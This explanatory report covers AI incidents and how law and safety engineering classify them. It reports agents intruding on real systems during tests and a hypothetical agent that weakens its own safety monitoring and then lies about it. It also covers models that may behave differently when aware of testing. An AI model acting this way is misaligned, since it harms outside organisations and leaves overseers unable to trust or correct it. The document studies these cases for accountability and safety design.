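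The same question divides Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that ran its own cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so the faulty connection that Anthropic had blamed in July played no part. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum, a technology news site, reported in October 2026 that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

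The nine runs also show the limits of repetition as a test. If all nine count as the same failure, the error-incoherence is $1 - 9/43$, or about 0.79. This would suggest a mainly erratic model, but the edited re-runs point to a fairly stable habit of pressing on.

### Independent checks

Anthropic was judging its own models, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It therefore signed an agreement with METR, an independent AI evaluator, for a separate investigation of the four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and staff. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company also gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have.

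That month METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, but the review does not give a verdict on the intrusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. METR has not yet published its conclusions on the incidents, so the September verdict is still the company's own.

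Outside investigators have already examined a comparable case at OpenAI, whose agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at the company for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's agents, OpenAI's had coordinated with one another over several days.

### Persistence and false denials

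OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that a model trained for long-running tasks has more opportunities to take unwanted actions the longer it keeps trying. During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw failures that its existing tests did not cover, and paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests and adding monitoring of whole runs.

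Suppose an agent takes a routine instruction as permission to weaken its developer's safety monitoring, and later falsely denies having done so. Weakening the monitoring could be mere over-persistence, since an agent that treats clearing every obstacle as part of the job could treat monitoring as another obstacle.

Persistence would not make the change to the monitoring harmless. Anthropic counts persistence as recklessness when it continues despite possible harm, and an agent that weakens its own supervision creates a hazard whatever its reasons. The false denial would be harder to explain by persistence. Misreading an instruction could explain the change, but not a wrong answer about it afterwards. The agent might have lost track of what it had done, or given the answer most likely to let it continue.

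Anthropic's methods could help tell these possibilities apart. The developer could rerun the agent from just before it acted, adding a plain statement that the monitoring must stay on. If the agent then left the monitoring on, it had more likely misunderstood what it was permitted to do. To test the denial, the developer could show the agent the record of the change and ask again. The agent should correct itself if it had lost track, so a repeated denial would be much harder to excuse as a mistake.

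The developer could act before knowing whether the agent was mistaken or misaligned. Removing an agent's ability to alter its own monitoring prevents the damage in either case. Clearer instructions would be enough only if the agent was mistaken. If it was misaligned, a more capable successor might be better at finding a way around them.

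## Where does the law separate an error from a safety incident?

Most laws on AI accidents depend on whether anyone came to harm, the kind and severity of the harm, and how the system contributed to it, rather than on whether the system was mistaken or misaligned. Lawmakers have set these criteria differently, so an event that a company must report in the European Union may not qualify as an incident in California. An event that nobody has to report may still lead to a claim for damages.

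### Actual and possible harm

In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions that would let regulators in different countries describe AI accidents in the same terms. According to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months. They define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

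- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. (Safety engineers usually use "hazard" to mean a source of harm or a dangerous state, not an event.) If a self-driving car loses track of a pedestrian, the event is an AI hazard if she happens to step back onto the pavement, and an AI incident if the car hits her and breaks her arm.

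The definition of an incident includes harm from a system's use as well as its malfunction. If a driver follows correct directions onto a flooded road and gets hurt, that counts as an AI incident even though the navigation app made no error. The definition also sets no minimum severity, so an injury as minor as a bruise counts.

The OECD sets a higher threshold for a "serious AI incident". It must involve a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious damage to property, communities or the environment.

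The OECD's definitions are not binding. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the paper that contains them, leaves each jurisdiction to choose which incidents and hazards to address. A law with penalties would probably need a stricter word than "plausibly", because almost any wrong medical label could plausibly lead to injury.

### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires companies to report only serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it results, "directly or indirectly", in at least one of these harms:

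- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of the terms are vague or undefined. In September 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidance to clarify them and invited comments until 7 November (*AI Act*, 2025). The final guidance may differ from the draft.

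The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. None of these is a serious incident by itself, but a misclassification becomes one if it leads to a harm on the list, however small the error. Two identical wrong reports from a screening model can therefore differ in legal status if a doctor spots the tumour in one case but not in the other.

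The draft also describes what makes each harm serious. Harm to health is serious if it leads to a hospital stay or involves a psychological illness that interferes with daily life. Damage to property must stop the owner from using the property for its intended purpose, and it should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, since the disruption must be irreversible. The Commission's examples include lost patient records that nobody can reconstruct and a disabled power substation that would take years to replace. An agent that blacked out a city for one night without damaging any equipment would not meet this condition, though a death during the blackout could still make the event a serious incident.

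The Commission's draft is less clear about systems that do harm while working as intended. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as well as the provider's technical documentation states. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a clinic's chatbot about heartburn, gets correct answers, and delays calling an ambulance. The OECD's definition counts this as an incident because his use of the system contributed to his injury, but the provider could argue that the draft does not, since the chatbot neither deviated nor malfunctioned. Leveson and Khlaaf would object that this reading leaves out accidents in which nothing deviated from the specification.

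### The causal link

Under the draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This is close to the counterfactual account of harm, and the words "in its concrete form" seem meant to deal with pre-emption. If a wrong report leads to a patient's death in March, the report is a cause even if another illness would have killed her in April.

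The causal link can also be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that "otherwise would have been easily identified". The comparison here is with what a doctor would have found without the wrong classification, so a hospital could not avoid a finding of causation by showing that its screening system saves more lives on average than its doctors do.

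The Commission would exclude harm that results from wrong, unexpected use or from unexpected errors by users. Whether the exclusion applies depends largely on what a provider should expect. After the Tempe crash, for example, a provider whose product relies on constant human attention could hardly call a lapse in that attention unexpected.

### Breaches of rights

Under Article 3(49), a breach of fundamental rights can be a serious incident even if nobody is injured or loses money. The Commission's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. As with the surnames in Varshney and Alemzadeh's solar loan project, the more accurate of two models could be the one that causes a serious incident.

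These examples don't fit easily with defining an incident as a deviation in performance, because a scoring system can exclude a whole neighbourhood while performing exactly as documented. The Commission clearly wants to count them as incidents anyway, which is a reason not to read "deviation" too strictly.

The Article does not say that a breach of rights must be serious, but under the Commission's draft, companies would report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", because otherwise authorities might receive many reports that require no action. To illustrate indirect causation, the draft also describes a lender that refuses a loan because a system wrongly flagged the applicant as unreliable. That single refusal would not meet the requirement of scale, though the applicant might still have a claim under other laws if it was discriminatory.

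### When companies have to report

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts infrastructure or is a widespread breach of EU law.

This duty, set out in Article 73, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an online copy of the amended text, shows that Article 73 is not among the provisions lawmakers postponed. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Because Article 73 covers only providers of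 high-risk systems, it is unclear whom, if anyone, it binds before 2 December 2027.

Older systems will mostly remain outside the rules even then. If a bank's scoring system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can also keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

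Other exclusions cover several familiar AI safety examples. For medical devices, Article 73 will require providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A missed tumour may therefore meet the definition of a serious incident but not be reportable under that Article, even though wrong scan analysis is one of the Commission's examples. Cars and aircraft fall outside Article 73 because they have their own safety laws, so the Article would not have covered the Tempe crash. In July 2026 lawmakers also excluded machinery and asked the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

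Companies may still have to report these events under other laws. But no single authority will automatically receive every serious incident, which will make it harder to notice when similar models fail in hospitals, cars and factories.

### Thresholds in California and New York

Two American states regulate the developers of the most powerful models and set much higher thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which take more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

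- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A system could therefore cause great harm without meeting the definition. If a model missed tumours in 500 patients at different hospitals, each miss would be a separate event, and none would involve the listed behaviour.

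SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. They also include even a single death or bodily injury if it results from loss of control of a model, or from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to its parameters.

A model's deception of its developer can count as a safety incident even if nobody is injured. The model must have used the deception to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Here the law does depend on something like the difference between a mistake and misalignment. An agent that weakened its own monitoring because it misread an instruction would probably not qualify. An agent that weakened its monitoring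 and then lied about it might, but the developer would first have to find out what the agent knew, which Anthropic found difficult in its investigations.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's original bill set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought the definitions close to California's. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

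These thresholds make sense for laws about catastrophes, for much the same reason that Google DeepMind deals with severe harms separately. But a developer with nothing to report under them has not shown that its product is safe.

### Liability for a defective product

A duty to report an incident is separate from a duty to pay for the damage. The EU's Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

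A wrong output does not automatically make a product defective. If a screening model misses 5% of tumours, a patient whose tumour it missed would have to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect better. The court might compare the model with a competent doctor, with rival products or with the manufacturer's own claims. A navigation app could also be defective without making an error, if people are entitled to expect flood warnings and it doesn't give them.

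Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. Under ordinary product liability, a manufacturer can often avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm this behaviour causes.

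The directive also helps claimants when nobody can fully explain the model. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, and the loss of data that people don't use for work at all. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not qualify for compensation. A biased refusal of credit can therefore be a serious incident under the AI Act without giving the applicant a claim under the directive.

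Information is not a product under the directive either. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. The case would be harder if a chatbot had given the advice, because its maker could call the answer information while the injured user could call it the behaviour of software.

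### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

A similar dispute reached an American court in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She argued that the company had designed a dangerous product and failed to warn users. The company replied that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech.

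In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so the court never made a final decision on whether the app was defective.

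Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They say that ChatGPT's design encouraged him to depend on it, and that the chatbot kept discussing suicide with him instead of ending the conversations. That November, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, which it said breached its terms of use. It also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. More families sued OpenAI the same month.

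The parents in these cases mainly object to how the chatbots behaved, not to false statements. A chatbot can keep a vulnerable person talking without making a factual error, so an accuracy test would miss the problem. The companies' replies weren't about accuracy either. Character Technologies relied on the legal status of the chatbot's words, and OpenAI on the user's conduct and on causation.

OpenAI's point about the 100 referrals is relevant to causation, because someone who was already considering suicide might have died without the chatbot. A court has to decide this from the evidence about one person. But the point does not settle whether the design was safe. If a safeguard has failed 100 times, one can ask why the system did not try something else.

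### Five events under four definitions

The table shows how the definitions apply to five invented events. The AI Act entries are for cases where the relevant rules have started to apply and no exemption covers the event.

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer in a trivia game | Neither incident nor hazard | Not a serious incident | Not reportable | No damage to compensate |
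| A screening model misses a tumour and the patient dies | Serious incident | Serious incident, but reportable under medical device law | Not reportable | Possible claim if the model was less safe than people may expect |
| A credit model refuses applicants because of their ethnicity | Incident, and serious if the breach is serious | Serious incident if it happens on a large scale | Not reportable | No claim for discrimination alone |
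| An agent breaks into an outside company's computers and nobody is injured | Incident if it harms property or breaches protected rights, otherwise probably a hazard | Reportable cybersecurity breach if a model with systemic risk was involved | Not reportable unless it causes catastrophic damage or involves the listed kind of deception | Usually no claim, because the company's property and data are for professional use |
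| A car loses track of a pedestrian, who steps back in time | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Not reportable | No damage to compensate |

All four definitions exclude the trivia answer, and none would include it if the answer were more badly wrong but still had no consequences.

A more worrying gap is that providers don't have to report near misses. The Commission describes Article 73 as partly an early warning system, but the provider of a high-risk system does not have to report an incident until harm has occurred. If a model misses 40 tumours and radiologists catch them all, the provider need not tell the authorities, who might first learn of the problem when patients are harmed at a clinic where nobody checked the scans. Requiring providers to report every hazard could produce too many reports, since the OECD's definition could cover thousands of ordinary misclassifications. One compromise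 would be to require reports of near misses only when a safeguard prevented serious harm.

### Models that are still in testing

The agent's intrusion is the hardest of the five events to classify, because Article 73 was not written for it. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyber offence.

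The definition in Article 3(49) covers AI systems but not the models inside them, so the Commission refers model developers to a code of practice that explains how to comply. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters. This category comes closer than Article 3(49)'s list of harms to covering an intrusion in which nobody is hurt.

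However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market or in service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether it applies when a model leaves a test environment that its developers believed was closed.

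The Act's wording partly supports both sides. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, which describes a planned trial better than an escape. But the preamble excuses a company's internal use of its own model only if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. An intrusion that exposed personal data would fail the second condition. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model already on sale when it was tested.

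The Commission told MLex that internal use such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks lawmakers need to update the Act if the exemption covers such incidents, because the risk begins when the technology becomes available, not when a company releases it. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" around an agent that has left its controlled environment.

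Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because the people whose systems an agent enters have the same interest in protection whether or not its developer has started selling it. But companies facing fines can reasonably expect the law to state their duties in advance, so Lagodinsky's request for clarification is also fair.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside this duty. OpenAI disclosed the attack to both the AI Office and the public. If reporting were voluntary, companies would be least likely to report the incidents they most want to hide.

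The Commission has been gathering information since the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic first supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

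Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, which Stanciuc (2026) cites in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An investigation on that basis would focus on what the companies did before the intrusions, such as whether they checked that a supposedly isolated network had no internet connection. The Commission might not have to decide whether each intrusion was a serious incident, but it would still have to show that the Act's duty to assess risks applies to a model in testing.

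## How do definitions of harm become engineering requirements?

Courts and regulators mostly judge events afterwards, but engineers must decide beforehand what a system may do. A rule such as "the car must not injure pedestrians" is little help to someone testing the car's camera software, which only draws boxes around objects and labels them. Engineers have to work back from the injury to something the tester can measure.

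### From a harm to a requirement

This usually takes five steps:

1. Name the harms, such as a pedestrian's death.
2. Find the hazards that can lead to them, such as a car that approaches a pedestrian without slowing down.
3. Decide how often each harm may happen, which is the tolerable risk.
4. Divide that risk among the parts of the system, including any people who supervise it.
5. Write safety requirements for each part. These are testable statements of what it must do, or never do, to keep the hazard within the tolerable risk.

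Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a University of York method that concentrates on the last two steps. For the third step, they suggest considering how well an existing system performs, safety standards, and the views of experts and users who know the setting. In cancer screening, for example, the limit should reflect how accurate human experts are and how closely a clinician checks the model's reports, with a stricter limit if the model works alone than if a doctor reviews every report.

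Engineers often grade risks in words when nobody has reliable numbers. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* combines four categories of severity with five of frequency, from "frequent" to "improbable". One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data did not properly represent some groups. She grades the severity of this risk as critical and its frequency as probable. Developers then choose a remedy, grade the risk again and continue until no unacceptable risk remains. The remedies become the safety requirements. Khlaaf leaves open the hardest step, which is estimating how often a learned system will fail.

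### Two statements about changing lanes

Khlaaf uses an automated car to illustrate the difference between a system requirement and a safety requirement. The system requirement is that the car must get into the right lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would require another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

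One requirement for a car comes from its purpose, and the car can meet it even while cutting in front of a lorry. A second comes from asking who could get hurt while the car fulfils that purpose, and a car that never leaves its lane meets it.

The second statement is also specific enough to test. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and wants to move in front of a car travelling at the speed limit of 25 metres per second (90 km/h). If the other driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before she brakes. As she slows to 15 metres per second at the permitted rate, the gap shrinks by another 25 metres. The automated car therefore needs a gap of at least 35 metres, and a tester can check whether it ever moves in front with a smaller one.

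Braking slightly harder than 2 metres per second squared would rarely hurt anyone. The limit applies to the hazard, well before any harm occurs, so testers can find violations without waiting for a crash.

The words "at a legal speed" make speeding drivers responsible for their own safety. If the other driver were doing 35 metres per second, a gap of 40 metres would still satisfy the requirement, but she would have to brake at about 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. Excluding speeding drivers is defensible as a rule about blame, but people do speed, so a hazard analysis should cover them too.

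In heavy traffic the two requirements can conflict, because a gap might not open before the turn. Engineers have to specify which one takes priority. If safety comes first, the car misses its turn and finds another route.

### How often may a camera miss a pedestrian?

The following figures are invented, but they illustrate how engineers can divide a tolerable risk among components. A pedestrian is in the path of an automated car 0.01 times an hour, or once every 100 hours, and collisions must stay below one in 10 million hours. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the share of encounters that the car may fail to handle:

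$$\frac{0.0000001}{0.01} = 0.00001$$

If the camera were the only protection, it could miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 100,000. A "miss" means failing to detect someone in time to stop, not losing sight of them in a single image.

Now add a second sensor, such as radar, and let the car brake if either sensor detects the pedestrian. The camera's limit becomes

$$p_{\text{camera}} \le \frac{T}{E \times p_{\text{second}}}$$

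where $T$ is the tolerable number of collisions per hour, $E$ is the number of encounters per hour, and $p_{\text{second}}$ is the share of camera misses in which the second sensor fails as well.

| Second sensor fails in | Camera may miss |
|---|---|
| Every camera miss, or there is no second sensor | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 of 10 camera misses | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 of 1,000 camera misses | 1 in 100 |

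The last two rows differ only in how closely the failures are linked. A radar might miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall but 1 in 10 of those the camera misses, perhaps because both have trouble detecting a person half hidden behind a parked van. If the engineers assumed independent failures and allowed the camera to miss 1 in 100, the car would hit 100 times as many people as they intended. Testing the radar separately wouldn't reveal this, so they would need to test it on the cases where the camera fails.

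The calculation also allocates all of the tolerable risk to the sensors. If faults in the brakes and planning software accounted for half of that risk, the camera's limit would be twice as strict.

If a driver prevented nine in ten of the remaining collisions, the limit could be relaxed to let the camera miss ten times as many pedestrians. Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to count the protection that people and backup components provide, but want them to account for people's tendency to trust automation too much. After the Tempe crash, nine in ten looks optimistic for someone who only watches.

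### Braking for nothing

A camera could meet any of these limits by reporting a pedestrian in every image, but then the car would brake constantly. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) encountered this trade-off when they built SMIRK, the emergency braking system described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only on simulated rural roads, and its developers published both the software and the full argument for its safety.

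Their main safety requirement is that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" and the "only if" lead to separate hazards:

| Hazard | Severity | Can the driver prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK misses a pedestrian | Very high | Usually, by braking |
| SMIRK brakes for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone it takes for a person | High, and possibly fatal | Hardly ever |

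Missing a pedestrian is a more severe hazard than false braking, but the driver has a better chance of preventing the harm. False braking slows the car sharply before the driver can react, and the driver behind may hit it. Relying on the driver is more reasonable with SMIRK than it was in Tempe, because SMIRK only assists a driver who is controlling the car the whole time.

False braking can also happen far more often than missed pedestrians, because a camera can miss a pedestrian only when one is present but can falsely detect one at any time. In the invented example, a camera that takes 10 images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If it falsely detects a pedestrian in one image per million and the car brakes each time, the car will brake for nothing about once every 28 hours. If one in 1,000 of these events leads to an injury, there will be 0.000036 injuries an hour, which is 360 times the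 limit for collisions with pedestrians.

One remedy is to brake only if both sensors agree, as SMIRK does. Its radar first finds an object, and the camera software then decides whether the object is a person. But the car then won't brake for a pedestrian whom either sensor misses. In the invented example, a camera that misses 1 pedestrian in 100 would put the car at least 1,000 times over its limit, however good the radar was. Engineers can therefore combine the same two sensors to protect against missed pedestrians or against ghosts, but they can't claim full credit for both.

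Engineers could instead make the system respond in stages, slowing gently if only one sensor detects a person and braking hard if both do. This helps when a few seconds remain, but it makes the system harder to analyse.

### What the model has to achieve

SMIRK's developers turned the two hazards into numerical requirements for the camera software. These apply to objects that the radar expects the car to reach in less than four seconds:

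| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy |
| Misses | Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Ghosts | Report no more than one false pedestrian per 1,000 images |
| Repeated misses | In 99% of runs of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once |
| Position | Place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position |
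| Speed | Process at least 10 images a second |

The requirement on repeated misses allows no more than 1% of five-image runs to contain two or more misses. If the software misses 7% of pedestrians in each image and the misses are independent, about 4% of runs will fail. To meet the requirement, it would have to miss no more than about 3.3% per image. Misses usually aren't independent, since someone in dark clothes is as hard to see in the next image. In the extreme case, the software misses the same 7% of people in every image, and 7% of runs fail. The requirement reflects the danger better than the error rate for single images does, because the car can safely lose track of a pedestrian for a tenth of a second but not for half a second.

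The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS. Engineers can't derive a tolerable number of collisions from that figure alone, because it doesn't include how often pedestrians appear or what other safeguards would protect them. Borrowed figures like this are useful in a demonstration, but for a car on a public road, engineers would need to justify the figure based on the risk.

Hawkins and colleagues want requirements for robustness as well as performance. A detector might have to find people in any pose and in all the lighting conditions it will encounter. They also warn against relying on one measure, since a model can do well on it and still behave in ways nobody intended. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than misreading it as 70, so a requirement should treat the two errors differently.

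Some requirements concern the training data. If a detector must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, the people who label the images need a rule about which part of a pedestrian to mark. One option in AMLAS is the part of the body closest to the road. The data must also represent the people the system will be used on. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind kidney failure model that doctors would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

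Errors in labels also limit how strict a requirement can usefully be. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors when the reference answers came from three specialists' discussion instead of their majority vote. If one label in 100 is wrong, a tester can't tell whether a model misses 1 case in 10,000, because most apparent misses will be labelling mistakes.

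### Four strategies for safer systems

Requirements set limits, but engineers still have to find a design that stays within them. Varshney and Alemzadeh adapt four strategies from Möller and Hansson's work on safety engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards.

**Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with helium instead of hydrogen. In machine learning, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can understand and inputs that cause the outcome. People can then find and remove a harmful rule before anyone relies on the model. Explaining a complex model afterwards doesn't count as inherently safe design, because the explanation isn't the rule the model uses.

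Giving a pedestrian detector simple, sensible rules seems a weaker safeguard than replacing the hydrogen in an airship. Without hydrogen, the gas can't burn, but the detector can still miss a pedestrian. Running a shuttle only on roads that pedestrians can't reach would be a closer equivalent.

**Safety reserves** leave room for error. If a bridge is designed for 10 tonnes and fails above 30, its safety factor is 3 and its safety margin is 20 tonnes. The automated car that needs a 35-metre gap could also use a reserve. If its sensors may overestimate distances by up to 10%, it should wait until the measured gap is at least 38.5 metres.

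Varshney and Alemzadeh also apply the idea to training. Let $\theta$ stand for something that developers don't know about the conditions of use, $R(h,\theta)$ for the expected loss of model $h$ under those conditions, and $R^*(\theta)$ for that of the best model they could have chosen had they known $\theta$. They then look for a model that keeps one of these quantities small:

$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\theta \big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)$$

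The first corresponds to a safety factor and the second to a safety margin, except that smaller is better here. Suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector don't know how much people will drive at night. The first two rows of this invented table give missed pedestrians per 10,000 encounters:

| | Best possible | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| At night | 4 | 12 | 6 |
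| Average if 10% of encounters are at night | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Largest ratio to the best possible | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Largest difference from the best possible | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Ordinary training would favour Model A, which has the lower average if the guess of 10% is right. Both kinds of reserve favour Model B. Model A loses its advantage if more than one encounter in seven happens at night, so Model B is the safer choice for developers who are unsure of that share. But both formulas only compare a model with the best available one. If that model also misses too many people at night, a perfect ratio of 1 doesn't make the car safe to drive at night.

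A similar limit can protect groups of people. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest that the risk of harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. But their formula compares the total harm in the two groups, so a system could cause more than 11 times as much harm per person to a group that makes up 10% of users and still meet the limit. Developers should compare the average harm per person, which is presumably what Varshney and Alemzadeh meant.

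**Safe failure** means that a system stays safe when it can't do its job. Electrical fuses and the switches that stop a train if the driver lets go work this way. A model can fail safely by declining to answer and passing the case to a person, which Varshney and Alemzadeh call the reject option.

It is hard to determine when a classifier should decline to answer. Classifiers usually report low confidence when a case lies near the boundary between two answers. This is a useful signal when the training data contains many similar cases, but a case unlike any in the data may fall far from the boundary and receive high confidence with no evidence to support it. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features, whatever the model's confidence.

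SMIRK includes a check of this type, which its developers call a safety cage. It rejects images that don't resemble the training data, so that SMIRK won't brake for a strange object. But it might also reject an image of a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Rejecting images reduces the risk of unnecessary braking but may increase the risk of hitting a pedestrian, so it counts as safe failure only if the driver is ready to brake. In a car there is also no time to get a second opinion, so the only options are to slow down, stop or hand over control.

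**Procedural safeguards**, such as audits, training and warnings, lie outside the system's core functions. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include software that warns inexperienced users when they are setting up a model wrongly, and public access to code and data so that outsiders can look for dangers. They note that outsiders need the data as well as the code because a model's behaviour depends on both.

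Surgical robots can use all four safety strategies. A surgeon can follow the robot's plan for stitching and correct it as the tissue moves. Planning before the operation can leave room for error. If something goes wrong, the team can restart the robot, continue by hand or postpone the operation. Engineers can simulate failures in advance to learn when each response is needed. Alemzadeh and other researchers examined 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration to learn which failures had hurt patients, and Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend focusing safety work on those failures. The reports also included injuries and interrupted operations involving robots that already had ways to fail safely, often because several things had gone wrong at once.

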